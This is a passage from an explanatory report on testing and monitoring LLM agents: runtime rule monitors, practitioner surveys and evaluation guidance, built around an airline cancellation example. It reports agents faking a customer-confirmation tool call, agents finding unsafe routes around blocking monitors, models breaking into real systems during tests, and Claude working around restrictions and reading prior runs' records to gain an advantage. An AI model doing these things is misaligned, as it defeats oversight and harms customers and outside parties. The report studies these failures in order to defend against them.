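In driving tests with a threshold of 70%, ProbGuard warned of a violation up to 38.66 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms but warned at most 15.84 seconds ahead. Its estimates are also based on only 30 recorded runs per task or scenario. The researchers calculated that a formal guarantee of the estimates' accuracy would take at least 530 runs for a household task.

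A blocking monitor also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. Suppose the rule forbids the agent from ever requesting an unapproved cancellation. One blocked request breaks this rule for the rest of the run, so the monitor might then block cancellations that the customer has approved. Ferrando describes a check that avoids this by judging each new request against what has actually happened. The check can guarantee prevention only if every action passes through it, so it can't block cancellations the agent makes by a route that bypasses the monitor.

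### Why conformance is only as good as the rules

Agent-C's 100% conformance follows from its design. It rejects every call that would break a rule, and Kamath and colleagues measured conformance against the same policies they had turned into rules. The result confirms that the software works, but a missing or badly written rule would not have lowered the score.

The airline's confirmation rule shows how this can happen. To make approvals visible to Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's agreement in the trace. The agent itself calls this tool, so it could do so without asking the customer and then cancel the booking. The run would still satisfy a rule that requires the call before a cancellation. The airline could reduce the risk by having its website record the customer's click on a confirmation button.

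Language models can help write rules, with mixed results. For AgentSpec, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87.3% of risky programs and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. But one of its household rules banned all pouring, even watering a plant, and some of its rules for code protected only the sensitive files named in its examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with Agent-C's shop rules. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, Claude's rules led to the same conformance and task success as the handwritten rules.

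In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) consider writing correct rules the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A mistranslated rule can be worse than no rule, because the monitor will enforce it as written and the team may believe they are protected.

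Blocking individual actions may also fail to make the whole task safe. An agent that can't cancel a booking without approval might instead change its date to one the customer can't use, and the confirmation rule would not apply. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Agent-C had higher success rates on the same benchmark, so this outcome isn't inevitable, and Dantas and colleagues give most of their main findings the lowest certainty rating.

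## What teams that build and run agents report

AgentSpec and Agent-C automatically allow or block an agent's actions. In 2025, many teams running agents left that decision to a person and also relied on people for much of their testing.

### A survey and 20 interviews

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover the 86 respondents who described an agent in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so most percentages are based on fewer than 86 people.

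| Finding | Share | Group it describes |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey respondents with deployed agents |
| A judge model checks it | 52% | The same 31 |
| Fixed rules check it | 42% | The same 31 |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey respondents with deployed agents |
| Technical performance, including reliability, is the top challenge | 38% | 29 survey respondents with deployed agents |
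| The team has no benchmark of its own | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

According to the study's abstract, 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system and weren't asked which mattered most. Twenty-three of the 31 respondents ticked some kind of human check, which could be expert review, checking citations by hand, crowdsourced ratings or people trying to break the agent. Sixteen ticked a judge model, and about 12 used both.

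If the 31 respondents were a random sample, the 95% interval for the 74% would run from 57% to 86%. But the researchers recruited them at agent conferences, through an online course and from their own networks, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The interviews are better evidence that people have the final say. Every interviewed team that used a judge model also had people review outputs. Two teams had the judge give each answer a confidence score, then sent experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. A team needs that sample to estimate how often its judge is confident but wrong.

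### Why most teams had no benchmark

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions of an agent to different users and compare the results. The other five teams had built their own benchmarks, four of them from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

A team automating insurance work had no public data, and collecting and labelling its own took months. It also learned of mistakes late, when a patient's approval was delayed or money was lost. Generating more test cases would not have helped this team much, because it lacked a quick way to tell whether a decision was right. Teams building coding agents did have a quick check, because they could compile the code and run its tests. Another team adapted its agent's tools and dialogue to each client, so a test suite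 written for one client wouldn't fit the next.

Many teams also limited what their agents could do, which reduces the damage from mistakes that testing misses. Six gave their agents read-only access to data. One of these agents diagnoses failures in running software and proposes a repair for an engineer to carry out. Three other teams ran their agents in isolated or simulated environments.

The airline could copy only part of this. Checking 10,000 cancellations a day at two minutes each would take its staff 333 hours a day. About half of the surveyed agents served the organisation's own employees, who can correct a mistake more easily than a customer can.

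The study's main results leave out agents that teams abandoned, so the results don't show that human checks or tight limits made the remaining agents succeed. They also describe practice in 2025, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### 27 companies linked to an accelerator

A second survey, reported in *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found that many young companies had little testing of any kind. Of 50 invited companies with links to a startup accelerator, 27 answered the questionnaire between December 2025 and January 2026. All 27 had AI products, and eight were still trying out a concept or running an internal pilot.

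Seven companies (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Nine (33.3%) relied on a few sample cases that someone inspected by hand. Three (11.1%) had structured test data with automated evaluation, and six (22.2%) used A/B test results to improve their product.

The 11.1% probably understates how many companies had automated tests. Each company picked one level on a five-step scale that ran from no criteria to A/B testing, so the six that picked A/B testing may also have had automated tests. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only 27 companies. Even if these companies were typical of others, the 95% interval for the share without criteria runs from 13% to 45%.

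After changing a model or a prompt, 17 companies (63%) had low confidence that the new version was better. Nineteen left testing to developers as a side task. The doubts about updates are reasonable, because the software around a model can affect its scores, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. On AlphaEval, a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.5 in Codex.

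Lu and colleagues used the survey to argue for their own benchmark and their method of building such benchmarks. They asked about AI products in general, so not all the answers are about agents.

### Tests in open-source projects

Test code shows which tests developers have written, without relying on what they remember or choose to report. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars.

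| Kind of test in the project | Projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or similar checks of the agent's behaviour | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

Many of the conventional tests check parts that work the same way every time, such as whether a tool reads its arguments correctly. Some security tests come closer to checking the agent's actions. The project Browser Use, for example, tests that its agent can't open a forbidden website by disguising the address. The study has no separate categories for property-based tests or generated inputs, so it can't show how many projects use them.

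Projects were much more likely to have a control than to test it with an attack. Of the 156 projects whose agents can send data or trigger actions elsewhere, 143 had some form of approval or authorisation. Dai and colleagues warn that such a control may cover one route to an action and miss another. For example, an agent might need permission to delete a file with its file tool but not with a shell command.

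The 5.1% figure is a poor guide to how many developers test for prompt injection, because companies can keep such tests private. For example, the 157 projects include OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, doesn't have to appear in the public code. The study also checked only whether tests exist, not how well they work.

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance, with developers concentrating on predictable parts such as tools and leaving prompts and planning largely unchecked. A changed prompt can make the airline's agent stop asking for confirmation while every test of the cancellation tool still passes.

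*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study called Tangent, which found that roughly 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. This is compatible with the 60.5% of projects that have security or safety tests, because a project needs only one such test to count. Huo and colleagues add that developers often inspect traces when looking for a fault but rarely turn those checks into automated tests.

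### Combining tests with evidence from users

Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends using a fixed suite alongside several other methods. The table summarises its advice.

| Method | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | Before release and after each change | Gives false confidence if the tasks don't resemble real use |
| Production monitoring | After release | Problems reach users first, and the right answer is often unknown |
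| A/B test | For large changes, with enough users | Takes days or weeks and reveals little about causes |
| User feedback | All the time | Few users report problems, and mostly severe ones |
| People reading traces | On a sample every week | Takes time and covers cases unevenly |
| Trained human raters | To calibrate judge models or assess subjective work | Costs a lot, and raters disagree |

The benefit of combining methods depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose the airline's suite misses 20% of faults and its monitoring misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 6% of faults escape both. But if both use the same judge model, and it classifies "fine, as long as there's no fee" as agreement, both will miss the fault when the agent makes the same mistake. People who read a sample of traces may notice it.

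The guide also recommends turning failures that users report into tests, starting with those that affect users most. Suppose a customer complains that the agent cancelled the wrong booking. The airline finds the trace, restores a copy of the database from before the conversation, and writes down what the agent should have done. It then runs the task on the unfixed agent to confirm that the failure recurs, fixes the agent, and keeps the task in its regression suite.

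One successful run after the fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. If the old agent failed in 10% of runs, the airline needs 29 clean runs, by the earlier calculation for rare failures, before an unfixed agent would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The airline should also vary the wording and the order of the bookings, because a fix may work only for the conversation in the complaint.

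A test suite made only of failures can make an agent overcorrect. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included both questions that needed a search and questions that Claude should answer from memory.

The guide suggests grading what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents often find valid routes nobody expected. That advice doesn't suit requirements about the path itself, such as the airline's confirmation rule. The guide's own examples include checks of tool calls and conversations.

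### Before-and-after figures from companies

Anthropic says the most effective teams combine these methods, and that teams with test suites can adopt a new model in days while others need weeks. Anthropic, which sells models to such teams, gives no data for either claim. In its examples, the video editor Descript switched from grading by hand to using models as judges, which people recalibrate from time to time, and Bolt built a test system for its app-building agent in three months. Neither example includes failure rates before and after the change.

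The guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found faults in the test, such as a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After repairs and a switch to less restrictive agent software, the same model scored 95%. A team that looked only at the first score might have spent weeks trying to improve an agent that was already good.

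In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) asked coding assistants to write evaluations for 20 agents. They counted an evaluation as a success if it ran the first time and gave meaningful results. Their system, EvalAgent, which supplies instructions, templates and current documentation, raised the success rate from 17.5% to 65%. Without this material, the rate fell to 30%.

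The unaided assistants often planned sensible criteria but then wrote code that only counted keywords, which can misjudge a conditional agreement. EvalAgent still failed about a third of the time, and the study didn't measure whether its evaluations reduced failures for users.

In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) replace the model's replies with prepared ones, so that every run is the same, and write automated checks on the trace. As in the tests of Amp, the real model isn't run. They report lower testing costs and better agents, but the evidence is case studies, with no comparison between teams that used the method and teams that didn't.

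OpenAI replayed conversations to forecast misbehaviour rates, then compared the forecasts with the real rates. This comparison is closer to what a team would want because it counts failures after release, but it measures how accurate the forecasts were and doesn't show that forecasting made failures rarer.

### Tests that reached real systems

More realistic tests can cause real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. They gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real.

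In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further cases, in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These cases show that telling a model it is in a simulation doesn't contain it. The instruction may make the model less careful, since nothing in a simulation can be hurt. Software outside the agent's control has to block connections by default and allow only those the test needs. Before the first run, a tester can check the block by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment.

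The January guide had already advised starting every run from a clean environment, but only to keep scores accurate. In some internal tests, Claude had gained an advantage by reading records left by earlier runs. Isolation now also has to protect people outside the test, and a clean copy of the database isn't enough for that. If the airline tests its agent on copied bookings but leaves the email tool connected, real customers could receive cancellation notices for flights they still hold.

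A check on the final database would miss those emails, so the airline also needs to monitor test runs for actions outside the test and have someone who can stop a run.

Disconnecting agents from live systems makes some tests less realistic. A browser agent that works on copies of websites won't encounter a recent redesign or a slow-loading page, and a simulated payment service may accept a card that the real one would reject. An airline could test most actions on copies and use the live payment service only for small refunds to its own accounts, with an employee approving each one.
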